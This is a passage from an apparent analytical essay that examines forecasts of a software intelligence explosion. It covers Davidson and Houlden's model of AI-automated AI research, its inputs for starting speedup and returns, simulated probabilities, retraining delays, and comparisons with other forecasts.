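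Oddly, a gentler start nearly doubles the chance of the most extreme outcome. Davidson and Houlden attribute this to the more aggressive values for r and the limit. Davidson has since said that the result surprised him, but that he thinks this variant is probably the best version of the model and deserves more tests of how it responds to its inputs.

A rough count supports their explanation. To fit ten years of progress into one, a simulation needs a limit at least ten years away and returns high enough to keep progress accelerating for most of that distance. The limit is that far away in 60% of draws in the main model and 90% in the variant. Suppose "high enough" means r above 2, which is true of 27% of draws in the main model and 43% in the variant. Both conditions then hold in about 16% of draws in the main model, close to the actual 17%, and in about 38% in the variant. The variant's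 actual figure is 32%, so the changed inputs alone would have raised the chance by more than it actually rose, and the gradual start probably lowers it by a few percentage points.

The new inputs are also more favourable than an earlier start justifies. After three years of progress, a simulated run of the variant is as far from the limit as the main model is at the start, so it should have the same r, 1.2. But r falls more slowly when the limit starts 14 years of progress away instead of 11, so it has only fallen from 1.7 to 1.34.

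### Two problems with the ramp

The published equations apply the doubling rule from the first step, when AI adds only 10% to the pace. That rule assumes that research labour grows in proportion to software, which is true only once AI does all the research. With r at 1.7 and p at 0.3, each doubling takes 92% as long as the last even if AI's boost stays at 10%, so the pace of software progress would more than triple within three years.

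With the median boost added, software doubles about 20 times in the first 16 months, which is five years of progress at the recent pace. By then the boost is only about 3 and has more than three and a half years left to rise. The boost alone would produce 11 or 12 doublings in those 16 months. In this variant, the intelligence explosion therefore begins almost immediately, and the gradual approach to full automation has little time to affect the result. A better version would phase in the feedback as AI takes over more of the research.

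The length of the ramp is also a problem. A boost that rises steadily from 1.1 to 8 over five years averages about 4.5, which would produce about 23 years' worth of software progress, or more than 11 years of AI progress overall. The variant allows for only three extra years. Such a ramp would cover most of the distance to a limit 14 years away before AI could do all the research, leaving little room for an explosion. Either the ramp has to be much shorter or most of the rise has to come near the end.

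Davidson also sees the variant as useful because it can stand in for hardware that keeps growing after full automation. A forecaster can pick a later, more capable starting point and choose a higher maximum boost to match. He estimates that three times as much hardware would make an explosion two to three times as fast, so ten years of progress might take six months instead of twelve. Total progress within a year would rise much less, perhaps from ten years' worth to eleven, because r drops below 1 soon afterwards and progress slows. By the model's formula, tripling both the experiment compute and the number of AI researchers multiplies the pace by 1.9, near the bottom of his range. Doubling f therefore has roughly the same effect as tripling or quadrupling the hardware.

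### Starting at the recent pace

Chan and colleagues implicitly set f to 1, the opposite approach from a sudden jump of 8. They average estimates from three subfields of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software multiplies the pace by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the pace increases tenfold after 8.5 doublings. They round this up to nine to get their 17 months.

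Progress in this calculation is slow at first. After a year, the pace is still less than three times the recent one. It reaches ten times five months later, and the doubling times add up to only 19 months in all, at which point the formula gives infinite software. At any moment, the time left is 19 months divided by how many times faster than the recent pace software is improving. A higher starting speedup therefore cuts out the slow early part:

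| Starting speedup, f | First doubling | Ten times the recent pace after | Ten times the starting pace after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Chan and colleagues) | 4.5 months | 17 months | 17 months |
| 2 | 2.3 months | 7.6 months | 8.6 months |
| 4 | 1.1 months | 2.9 months | 4.3 months |
| 8 | 17 days | 0.5 months | 2.1 months |

With f at 8, the pace has to rise by only a quarter to reach ten times the recent pace, which takes about two weeks. The feedback still matters, because it raises the pace to 80 times the recent one after two months. But the calculation leaves out real limits on software and on the speed of experiments, so the later figures mean little.

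Setting f to 1 is hard to defend as a forecast, but calculating f from these exponents gives an absurd answer. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. With 900 times the labour, f would be almost 14,000, and software would double every quarter of an hour. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models have been checked only against growth of a few percent a year and may fail when research labour becomes enormous. Their exponents may describe how progress responded to a growing field over decades, but they can't describe what happens when the workforce suddenly multiplies.

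A model that includes the rest of the economy also starts slowly. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model two feedback loops, one in which several research sectors make each other more productive and another in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this in their model as long as task automation advances fast enough.

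Six years is almost four times the 19 months that Chan and colleagues' calculation implies, and the models differ too much to trace the gap to one cause, but they have the same general shape. If the path to the six-year point followed the same arithmetic, the pace would take three years to double and would reach ten times its starting level only about seven months before the end. An observer two years in could reasonably conclude that nothing unusual was happening. So a modest early speedup is weak evidence about whether an explosion is coming, and models that start with f near 1 can reach the same point as those that start with f at 8, only later.

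### What AI had done to the pace by 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines whether the loop is already strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or hardware. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. It estimates that tripling the efficiency of algorithms, which has taken about a year, raises a model's score by around seven points. Research inputs have also roughly tripled each year. For AI to replace that growth, a seven-point gain would have to triple the effective amount of research, so each point would have to increase it by about 15%.

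To estimate the actual figure, the paper compares two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. More recently, engineers at Anthropic estimated in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. A 15% gain per point would have required more than a ninefold gain overall.

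The paper treats the fourfold figure as very likely too high, and it cites another survey, by METR, in which technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Individual workers also gain more than research as a whole does, because labour is only one input to research. These points suggest that the true figure is below 9%.

Two other considerations make the conclusion less secure. The 15% threshold assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but the paper also lists an estimate of a tenfold annual gain that counts every stage of development. With that estimate and the same growth in research inputs, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If productivity had risen 1.5-fold over the first ten points and the rest of the fourfold gain had come in the last six, each of those six would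 have added about 18%. The paper itself predicts that the return is rising and doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues, who cite it, think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

Whether the loop sustains itself depends on r and doesn't determine f. The same surveys give a rough idea of how much the pace of software progress has already risen. If a fourfold gain in productivity is equivalent to having four times as many researchers, it multiplies the pace by 4^0.3, or 1.5. If it is equivalent to having researchers who think four times as fast, and λ doesn't apply to speed, the pace doubles. METR's lower figures give a multiplier between 1.1 and 1.4. So AI had probably sped up software progress by a factor of 1.1 to 2 by mid-2026, and if f is 8, most of the speedup is still to come.

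### Why early measurements say little about the last step

It would be a mistake to draw a line through these small speedups and extend it to full automation. Suppose that research consists of many tasks, all of them necessary, and that AI does some of them almost instantly while people do the others. Automating half of the work then lets the same people do twice as much research, and automating 90% lets them do ten times as much. With p at 0.3, the pace changes as follows:

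| Share of research labour automated | Effective labour | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35× | 1.1× |
| 50% | 2× | 1.2× |
| 80% | 5× | 1.6× |
| 90% | 10× | 2.0× |
| 99% | 100× | 4.0× |
| All, with 900 times the labour | 900× | 7.7× |

The first row uses Anthropic's figure for August 2026, which is the company's own rating of who leads the work rather than a measure of the share of labour saved. Researchers could also do better than the table suggests by shifting towards methods that rely on the tasks AI does well. Even so, the table shows the pace only doubling over the first nine-tenths of the way to full automation, then almost quadrupling over the last tenth.

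Assuming a sudden jump is therefore less wrong than it first seems. If AI takes over the last tenth of the tasks within a few months, the pace will rise nearly fourfold in that time, and earlier systems will have little time to use up the easy improvements. If the last tenth takes years, perhaps because research judgement is hard to automate, then software may get a year or two ahead of trend, and f will fall towards 4 or 2. f depends more on how long research stays at 90% or 99% automation than on how long it takes to get there.

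Current measurements can help estimate p, which determines how much extra labour speeds up progress. The estimate requires both the gain in labour productivity and the gain in the pace of progress, and companies have mostly reported the first. Suppose AI had really made researchers four times as productive. If software progress were 1.3 times as fast as without AI, p would be 0.19, and 900 times the labour would give an f of 3.6. If it were twice as fast, p would be 0.5 and f would be 30. The difference between 1.3 and 2 would be hard to notice in a year of data on algorithmic progress, but it changes f by a factor of eight. The calculation also assumes that p stays the same between 4 times the labour and 900 times, which it won't if a shortage of compute begins to limit progress.

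*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes ways to get better estimates. The most informative is for companies to give teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and experiment compute. This is expensive, although AI labour could take the place of people. A cheaper way is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the answers would be 1.23, 1.23 and 1.52 times as much. λ can be calculated from the last answer, and α by comparing it with the first. If managers said that doubling both would help more than doubling either one alone, by a much wider margin than the model predicts, that would be evidence that compute limits what extra labour can do.

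## Working out the size of the explosion from the starting speedup and the returns

The size of a software intelligence explosion can mean three things. Total progress is how far software improves before it reaches the effective limit. Peak pace is the fastest rate of improvement. One-year progress is the amount of AI progress in the fastest twelve months, measured in years of progress at the recent rate. A forecast can be large on one measure and small on another.

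In Davidson and Houlden's model, the starting speedup f only rescales time, so total progress doesn't depend on it and peak pace is proportional to it. Progress in the first year depends on f, the returns r and the distance to the limit, because a simulation with a higher f gets further along the same curve in twelve months. The first year with f at 8 produces as much progress as the first four years with f at 2.

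Total progress is a poor guide to how much progress anyone would live to see. With the median inputs and a limit 44 doublings away, software gets halfway to the limit in about eight months and three quarters of the way in about three years, but it would complete the fortieth doubling only after some 130 years, because r is close to zero by then. The limit matters mainly because it determines how quickly r falls.

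### If the returns stayed constant

The simplest case is r = 1, where the growing difficulty of research exactly cancels the growing workforce, so the pace of software progress stays constant. With f at 8, software doubles every 11.4 days. That gives 32 doublings in a year, which is eight years of software progress or four years of overall progress. Three years of overall progress in a year would require an f of 6.

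As an example with acceleration, Davidson and Houlden take r = 2.5 and p = 0.3. Each software doubling then multiplies the pace by 2^0.18, so the pace doubles after every 5.6 software doublings, which they round to five. With f = 8, the first doubling of the pace takes about seven weeks, the next about three and a half, and the formula gives infinite software after 14 weeks. Ord suggests reading such a result as physicists read a singularity in a model, as a sign that something the model leaves out must take over before then. A model can still be useful before that point, and because growth is so fast near the end, a short time can cover a very large range of capabilities.

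Davidson and Houlden describe 2.5 as close to their median for r in the cases where r exceeds 1. But their log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6 has a median of 1.9 in those cases. With r at 1.9, the pace doubles only every seven software doublings, even before r starts to fall.

### When the returns fall towards the limit

In the simulation r falls by the same amount with every doubling, so an explosion accelerates only until r reaches 1. If r starts at r₀ and the limit is N doublings away, this happens after N(1 − 1/r₀) doublings. Adding up the gains in pace until then gives approximately

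$$\frac{\text{peak pace}}{\text{starting pace}} \approx 2^{\,pN\left(1-\frac{1}{r_0}-\frac{\ln r_0}{r_0}\right)}$$

The starting speedup doesn't appear on the right-hand side. Running the four lines of the program with p at 0.3 and N at 44 gives slightly higher figures than the formula:

| Starting r | Doublings until r reaches 1 | Peak pace relative to the start | Peak software pace at f = 8, relative to the recent pace | Time to the peak at f = 8 |
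|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7 | 1.2× | 9× | 12 weeks |
| 2 | 22 | 4.3× | 34× | 17 weeks |
| 2.5 | 26 | 9× | 72× | 15 weeks |
| 3.6 | 32 | 31× | 250× | 12 weeks |

At the median r of 1.2, the feedback loop adds only about 17% to the starting pace before progress begins to slow, so almost all the speed comes from f. When r is below 1, as in 42% of the simulation's draws, the peak is f itself. The acceleration multiplies the pace by more than four only when r starts at 2 or more, which happens in about 27% of draws. Because f multiplies the effect of the feedback, an error in f changes the peak by the same factor in every row.

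Progress in the first year responds less evenly. The next table gives the number of software doublings in that year, again with p at 0.3 and N at 44. Dividing that number by eight converts it into years of overall progress.

| Starting r | f = 2 | f = 8 | f = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| 1.2 | 9 | 26 | 34 |
| 3.6 | 41 | 44 (the limit) | 44 (the limit) |

At the median r, raising f from 2 to 8 nearly triples the first year's progress, but raising it from 8 to 32 adds less than a third, because the extra progress comes after r has fallen well below 1. At r = 0.4, each fourfold increase in f adds just three or four doublings. At r = 3.6, software almost reaches the limit within the year even at the lowest f, and the time it takes to get there ranges from one month to more than a year, depending on f.

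The starting speedup, f, matters most when the returns, r, are in the middle of their range, where progress neither collapses nor accelerates out of control. The evidence puts r in this middle range.

### The evidence on r

Davidson and Houlden start from research by Epoch AI on computer vision, the field that teaches computers to interpret images. Each time the number of researchers doubled, the efficiency of training doubled about 1.4 times. They consider this the best data available and adjust it in five steps:

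| Adjustment | Effect | r |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after pretraining as well | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer exploit each new scale of hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen on the way to full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

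The fraction 9/16 is the ratio of two estimated doubling times for training efficiency in computer vision. Epoch AI found a doubling time of nine months. OpenAI found one of 16 months when it held performance on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet fixed. Davidson and Houlden treat OpenAI's figure as closer to what researchers would achieve without ever-larger hardware, though they note that it isn't quite a measurement at fixed scale, since the hardware needed for a fixed level of performance shrinks over time.

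The final 1.2 is close to the original 1.4 only because large corrections upwards and downwards nearly cancel. None of the corrections is precise, and the first matters most. It is the conversion from training efficiency to software that Davidson and Houlden also used for the three-month doubling time. Keeping the rest of the chain unchanged, and letting r lose three tenths of its value in the last step as they do, gives these results:

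| Software doublings per doubling of training efficiency | Basis | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Davidson's later check against a survey of researchers | 0.7 |
| 1.7 | Small machine-learning experiments | 1.0 |
| 2 | Chosen value | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | Studies of human productivity | 1.5 |

The first row comes from a calculation that Davidson made after publication, in reply to a reader who doubted that smarter AI can be modelled as more AI. His median inputs imply that a tenfold increase in effective training compute makes research four times as fast. He got 2.2 times when he instead used survey answers about how much more productive the best researchers are, together with an estimate of how much compute it takes to move up the ranks of human experts. He concluded that he might have given too much weight to capability. But he also noticed that the lower figure oddly implies that training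 with twice the effective compute would help research less than running twice as many copies of the old model. The conversion to 1.1 doublings is approximate, and that row deserves less weight than the others.

To test how much depends on converting capability into copies, Davidson and Houlden also estimate r from efficiency alone. They reduce the 1.4 to about 1, because a gain in training efficiency produces a smaller gain in running efficiency, then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for other ways of making models cheaper to run. They call this broadly consistent with 1.2. But this estimate leaves out the last three adjustments in the main estimate, all of which lower r. Applying them would give 0.3 to 0.6, which suggests that without gains in capability the explosion would probably fizzle. The same Epoch AI research on other kinds of software gives values for running efficiency from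 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for one class of problem-solving programs, which doesn't narrow the range.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, repeated the estimate for three fields of AI. They used the number of published papers to measure research effort and an average growth rate to measure software. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, and Chan and colleagues used these figures in their 17-month calculation. The 90% interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.2, is entirely above 1. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) both include 1 and together span 0.38 to 2.7.

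Ho and Whitfill don't put much trust in these numbers. Counting papers on language models misses relevant work from other fields, such as residual connections, which the transformer relies on and which came largely from computer vision. Counting only a company's own staff and chips misses academic research. Academia has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies, so including it would lower the estimated growth in inputs and raise the estimate of r. For output, they have only one average rate of improvement per field and must assume that software improved steadily, although reasoning models may have sped it up.

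Their second method uses data from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. If software grows at a steady rate, then r before any allowance for fixed compute is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research inputs:

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{\epsilon_K\, g_K + (1-\epsilon_K)\, g_L}$$

Here g_A, g_K and g_L are the continuously compounded annual growth rates of software, research compute and staff. The weight on compute, ε_K, is compute's share of research spending. They put g_A at 1.1, g_K at 1.3, g_L at 0.85 and ε_K at about 0.67, which gives a ratio of 0.96.

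This is already below 1, and accounting for fixed compute lowers it further. If compute supplies two thirds of research input and stops growing, extra AI labour increases only the remaining third. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide all their estimates by three, which turns 1.2 to 1.9 into 0.4 to 0.6. Davidson and Houlden make a similar correction but subtract only a quarter. If they had subtracted two thirds, their final r would be about 0.5, near the bottom of their range.

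The disagreement is about what kind of compute drove past progress. If near-frontier experiments matter most, as Davidson and Houlden argue, growth in compute contributed little to past progress, and stopping that growth would slow progress only a little. If smaller experiments contributed a lot, the full division by three is closer to correct. A compromise would be to use the weight of one half that they give to labour elsewhere in the model, which halves r in the same step instead of dividing it by three and gives a final value of 0.8.

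Chan and colleagues give reasons why estimates of r may be too high or too low. Estimates from a period of rapid hardware growth may include gains that came from hardware rather than software, so r would be lower with hardware fixed. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after pretraining and treat researchers as interchangeable, when it may be that no number of mediocre researchers can equal one genius. Accounting for either would raise r. Chan and colleagues also point out that the estimates measure training efficiency, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the efficiency of running models, and nobody knows whether the returns are the same for both.

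On this evidence, r is about as likely as not to exceed 1 at full automation. The 58% probability in Davidson and Houlden's simulation is reasonable, but it depends on the centre and width of a range they chose by judgement. A median r of 0.8 would be about as defensible as 1.2.

Automation still has a large effect when r is below 1. With f at 8, r at 0.8, a distant limit and no new hardware, software doubles about 17 times in the first year, which is twice the recent overall pace. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* also covers the possibility that no software intelligence explosion happens, but it assumes that hardware keeps growing at a constant rate. It estimates how much automation speeds up software progress, and one of its two sources of speedup is faster growth in the research workforce after automation.

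### What the simulation predicts

Davidson and Houlden put these ranges together in a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times with inputs drawn at random. It gives the following chances of compressing AI progress:

| Overall progress at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They ask readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. Their variants with a gradual boost and with retraining time don't change the conclusion that three years of progress in one year is likely and ten years of progress is not.

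The 18% conflicts with the paper's own conversion between years and doublings. Davidson and Houlden write that they convert the distance to the limit into doublings at four a year. The furthest limit they allow, 16 years away, would then be 64 doublings away, or eight years of overall progress. Ten years of overall progress takes 80 software doublings, so no run could reach it, however high f and r were.

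The likeliest explanation is a difference of units. They describe the four as doublings of effective compute, and they count one doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software. A year of distance would then be eight software doublings, which also agrees with their assumption that software supplied only half of recent progress. A rough integration over their input ranges, with p fixed at 0.3, supports this reading:

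| Software doublings per year of distance | At least 3 years in one | At least 10 years in one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 47% | 0% |
| 8 | about 57% | about 17% |
| Published result | 57% | 18% |

The close match suggests that the simulation used eight, but the paper doesn't explain the conversion, and only the published code can confirm this. Anyone who reimplements the model from the paper's description should check this first, because taking the four literally would reduce the chance of the most extreme outcome to zero.

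If eight is right, the median distance to the limit is 88 doublings instead of 44. Software then improves for longer before r reaches 1, and the first-year table changes as follows:

| Starting r | f = 2 | f = 8 | f = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 9 | 36 | 53 |
| 3.6 | 86 | 88 (the limit) | 88 (the limit) |

With the median inputs, the first year brings about 4.4 years of overall progress instead of 3.2. The peak pace is still only a third faster than the starting pace, so most of the speed still comes from f. But at r = 3.6, the peak pace is nearly 900 times the starting pace. At that pace, with f at 8, software would double every 19 minutes, far less time than any training run takes.

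### How much the forecast depends on f

The same rough integration, with eight doublings per year of distance, shows how the headline probabilities change when f is known and the other inputs are still uncertain:

| Starting speedup, f | At least 3 years in one | At least 10 years in one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 10% |
| 4 | 50% | 15% |
| 8 | 60% | 20% |
| 16 | 65% | 20% |
| 32 | 75% | 20% |

These figures are rounded to the nearest 5%. The chance of three years of progress in one year nearly doubles over the range of f. Cutting the median f from 8 to 4, on the assumption that earlier AI will have used up the easy improvements, lowers that chance by about ten percentage points, which is well within the range produced by uncertainty about r.

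Once f reaches 8, the chance of fitting ten years of AI progress into one year hardly depends on f. Progress that fast requires a limit at least ten years of progress away and an r high enough to keep progress accelerating for much of that distance. Davidson and Houlden think both conditions are plausible but unlikely to hold together. They also say that 30 years of progress in one year won't happen without a major paradigm change, because it would take thirty tenfold gains in efficiency beyond the first AI that can automate research.

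The three-year result depends less on an explosion than it seems to. If r is 1 and progress doesn't accelerate, fitting three years of progress into one only requires f to exceed 6, which happens in 60% of draws. The feedback loop raises the total in some runs and lowers it in others, and these effects roughly cancel. The claim of "more than three times as fast" therefore rests mostly on the evidence for the value of f.

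Davidson and Houlden compare this growth with past progress. Three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT's first model, GPT-3.5, from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress is a thousandfold increase and six years is a millionfold. They cite an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase might allow a thousand times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. By this estimate, a company that began with 30,000 expert-level AIs at 30 times human speed would end up with 30 million at 120 times human speed. Each would exceed the best human expert by about three times the gap between the best expert and a typical one.

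### The comparison with *AI 2027*

Davidson and Houlden use the same scale to compare their forecast with *AI 2027*, whose median path takes eight months to go from the superhuman coder to a superintelligent AI researcher. *AI 2027* places that researcher above the best human by twice the gap between the best human and a typical employee of a leading AI company. Davidson and Houlden treat the typical employee as the thousandth best in the world, so that gap is a thousandfold improvement in rank, and twice the gap is a millionfold improvement. They add another hundredfold because their AI starts at the level of an average employee, which brings the total to a hundred-millionfold. By Greenblatt's estimate, that improvement takes about a millionfold increase in effective compute, or six years of AI progress.

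Six years of progress in eight months is nine times the recent overall pace. If hardware stays fixed, software would have to improve 18 times as fast as it has recently to match that, which is about twice the peak speed in the median run of Davidson and Houlden's model. *AI 2027* then has AI become superintelligent in every cognitive field within five more months. If that takes another four years' worth of progress, the whole path covers ten years of progress in 13 months. Davidson and Houlden estimate that their model gives about a 20% chance of a faster explosion than this.

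They acknowledge that the comparison is fragile. It depends on one person's guess about how rank converts into compute, on treating the superhuman coder as equivalent to their own starting point, and on the four years they assume for the last stage. Still, it shows that the two forecasts overlap despite their different methods. *AI 2027* mainly estimated how long people would need to reach each milestone and divided by a speedup, so it relied much less on r.

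Davidson and Houlden compare their forecast with that of Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last beyond a tenfold gain in algorithms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, by contrast, found a transition from human-level AI to superintelligence within days or weeks plausible. With the median inputs and a limit 88 doublings away, acceleration lasts for about 15 software doublings, or roughly a hundredfold gain in training efficiency, after which progress continues but slows.

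### Whether the numbers claim too much

When Davidson published the results online, a critic objected that the model is much more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs. The critic's example was the claim that better data could make learning "at least 3X and plausibly 300X" more efficient than in humans. The paper doesn't explain why the upper figure isn't three thousand or three million, and known physical limits barely constrain it. Much of the evidence for f comes from guesses by five employees of AI companies. The critic worried that people who saw a 40-page paper with a Monte Carlo simulation would assume it contained far more evidence than it did, and that some would base decisions on it.

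Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code and that the paper is long because it estimates each input in several ways. He accepted that his range for the limit was too narrow, removed the word "exactly" from his claim to forecast how big an explosion would be, and added warnings about guesswork. But he disagreed that the paper contains no evidence about size. He argued that a small explosion is more likely because r may already be below 1, that ten tenfold gains in efficiency would be far more than machine learning has ever achieved, and that an estimate of how far AI falls short of human learning gives some idea of how much room for improvement is left.

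He also argued that writing the model down lets others correct it, as another reader did in the discussion. The reader added up the possible gains beyond human learning and got an upper end of 14 tenfold gains, where the paper had 12. Davidson had already cut the paper's figure to ten out of caution. He kept the ten, corrected the sum, and reran the simulation with an upper end of 16. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, from roughly 15%, and the chance of 15 years of progress in four months rose from almost zero to about 10%.

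This exchange supports the critic on the extreme outcomes and Davidson on the moderate one. An estimate that changes by more than half when one input is guessed differently can't guide a decision by itself. The three-year figure is much more robust, because most runs that achieve it never get near the limit. It still depends on guesses about f and r, but several sources of evidence support those guesses, and a reader who disagrees can see what a different value would do.

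Another reader objected to treating software as a single quantity that includes training data. Much past progress came from text that already existed on the internet, and AI researchers can't find another source like it. Davidson agreed that the neglect of data is one of the model's biggest weaknesses and that AI systems would have to create data themselves, for example by building practice environments. He thought this data might be better than the internet's, which is poorly suited to teaching practical tasks. Ho and Whitfill propose measuring how much past software progress came from better data, since a large share would make them less confident that an explosion is possible. In the model, a shortage of data would lower r, and if it were already slowing research when AI took over that work, it would lower f too.

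## Testing the result against the time that training takes

At the median f of 8, software doubles about every 11 days at the start of the explosion. Training a frontier model takes much longer. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days, and Chan and colleagues say current runs can take three months or more. At the starting pace, software would double about eight times during one 90-day run.

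Epoch AI estimated from data on 38 models that frontier training runs have also been getting longer, by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expected this growth to stop around 2027, when runs would last about nine months, because a company planning a longer run would do better to wait and then start a shorter one with better algorithms and chips.

### Why the equations contain no delay

In the law of motion, each improvement enlarges the AI workforce immediately. This is roughly right for a change that lets the existing model run on less compute, but a better training algorithm adds nothing to the workforce until the company has trained a new model with it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) instead includes a delay between an improvement in capability and the resulting increase in research productivity, and allows for part of the gain to be lost along the way.

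If the AI workforce stayed as it was on the first day for 90 days, it would find about five doublings' worth of software improvements, with f at 8 and β at its central value of 0.25. In Davidson and Houlden's median simulation, software doubles eight or nine times in those 90 days because the improvements add to the AI labour.

### Spending some progress on shorter runs

In a variant of their model, Davidson and Houlden assume that each time the pace of software progress doubles, a company must halve the length of its training runs. A company that doubles its training efficiency can either train a better model in the same time or train an equally good model in half the time. If software had to double N times before the pace doubled in the original model, it has to double N + 1 times in the variant, because one doubling is used to shorten training.

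In the program, N is the reciprocal of the exponent in the doubling rule, apart from its sign. With x = p(1/r − 1), the new rule is

$$\text{next doubling time} = \text{last doubling time}\times 2^{\,x/(1+|x|)}$$

Reimplementations of the variant should use this version rather than the intermediate formula in the paper's derivation, which omits the absolute value and would make progress accelerate faster when r is above 1.

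| r | p | Each doubling relative to the last, main model | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 137% | 124% |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 97% | 97% |
| 2.5 | 0.3 | 88% | 90% |
| 3.6 | 0.6 | 74% | 81% |

At the median inputs, N is 20, so adding one makes almost no difference. The change is large only when software would have accelerated very quickly. When r is below 1, the rule works in reverse, because a company whose progress is slowing can afford longer runs, and progress slows less than before. The simulation results hardly change:

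| Overall progress at the recent rate | Main model | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years within one year | 56% | 57% |
| At least 3 years within four months | 41% | 41% |
| At least 10 years within one year | 17% | 19% |
| At least 10 years within four months | 12% | 14% |

The small increases probably come from the slower decline after r falls below 1.

Adding a single doubling to N seems too little by the paper's own conversion. Halving the length of a training run uses up one doubling of training efficiency, and Davidson and Houlden treat the lost capability as equivalent to about 1.5 software doublings, so N should rise by about 1.5. This barely affects the median case, where N would go from 20 to 21.5.

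A more important limitation is that the variant leaves f unchanged. Davidson and Houlden say that their estimate of the starting pace already accounts for training time, so the variant changes only how the pace develops afterwards. Their evidence for f only partly supports this. The researchers interviewed by Forethought estimated how long the whole field would take to make a given amount of progress, so they could have allowed for training. Neither the economic formula that gives 15 nor the poll about working with less compute includes training time. A forecaster who relies on the interviews therefore shouldn't subtract training time again, but one who calculates f as 900^p hasn't yet subtracted it.

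### Forethought's slower estimate for a sudden start

The argument for N + 1 comes from Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It estimates that without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining raises this to six, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. Forethought concludes that retraining would slow an explosion but not prevent it. In a very aggressive case where one doubling would be enough without retraining, retraining raises the number to two.

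Forethought also built simple spreadsheet models, and these give much longer delays. The models start with an AI whose training took 100 days and 10²⁹ FLOP, and with training algorithms that become twice as efficient every month. In the version with retraining, the company uses half its compute for research and half to keep training the model with the latest algorithms. The new algorithms have little effect at first because the model already contains 100 days of training. Effective training compute rises by only 60% in the first 60 days. Forethought measures the length of the explosion as the time until capabilities become infinite in the model:

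| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run of 100 days | First run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes the explosion about three times as long if the first training run takes 100 days and about twice as long if it takes 30 days. Part of the delay may come from splitting the chips between training and research, since the version without retraining uses all of them for research.

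Forethought attributes the difference between 20% and a factor of three to what happens before full automation. In the N + 1 argument, companies have been shortening their runs as progress sped up, so the runs are already short when AI takes over the research. In the spreadsheets, progress jumps to about ten times its old pace while runs still take three months. Davidson and Houlden's main model has the same kind of jump, but their retraining variant uses the rule for a gradual approach to full automation. If AI takes over the last research tasks suddenly, f stays high, but companies have little time to shorten their runs. Training delays therefore matter most in the cases with the highest starting speedups.

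### Ord's argument about generation time

Forethought's argument also depends on companies being able to keep shortening their training runs. Forethought notes that retraining could slow an explosion much more if companies can't spread training over enough chips at once. To keep up with 1,000 times the recent pace, a 90-day run would have to finish in about two hours.

Ord asks what happens if there is a minimum length. He replaces the continuous equations with a series of rounds. Aₙ is the level of AI after n rounds, and Tₙ is the generation time of the nth round. He proves that A reaches infinity by some finite date if and only if both of these conditions hold:

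$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} (A_{n+1}-A_n) = \infty$$

The Zeno condition, on the left, requires rounds to shorten fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. The boundlessness condition, on the right, requires the gains to add up to more than any fixed number, though each gain can be small.

For example, suppose every round takes three months and squares the level of AI, starting from 2. The level is 4 after three months, 16 after six, 256 after nine and 65,536 after a year. It grows faster than any exponential but is finite on every date. If each round instead adds only 1 but takes half as long as the one before, the rounds take 3, 1.5, 0.75 months and so on. These times add up to six months, so the level passes every number before the six months are over.

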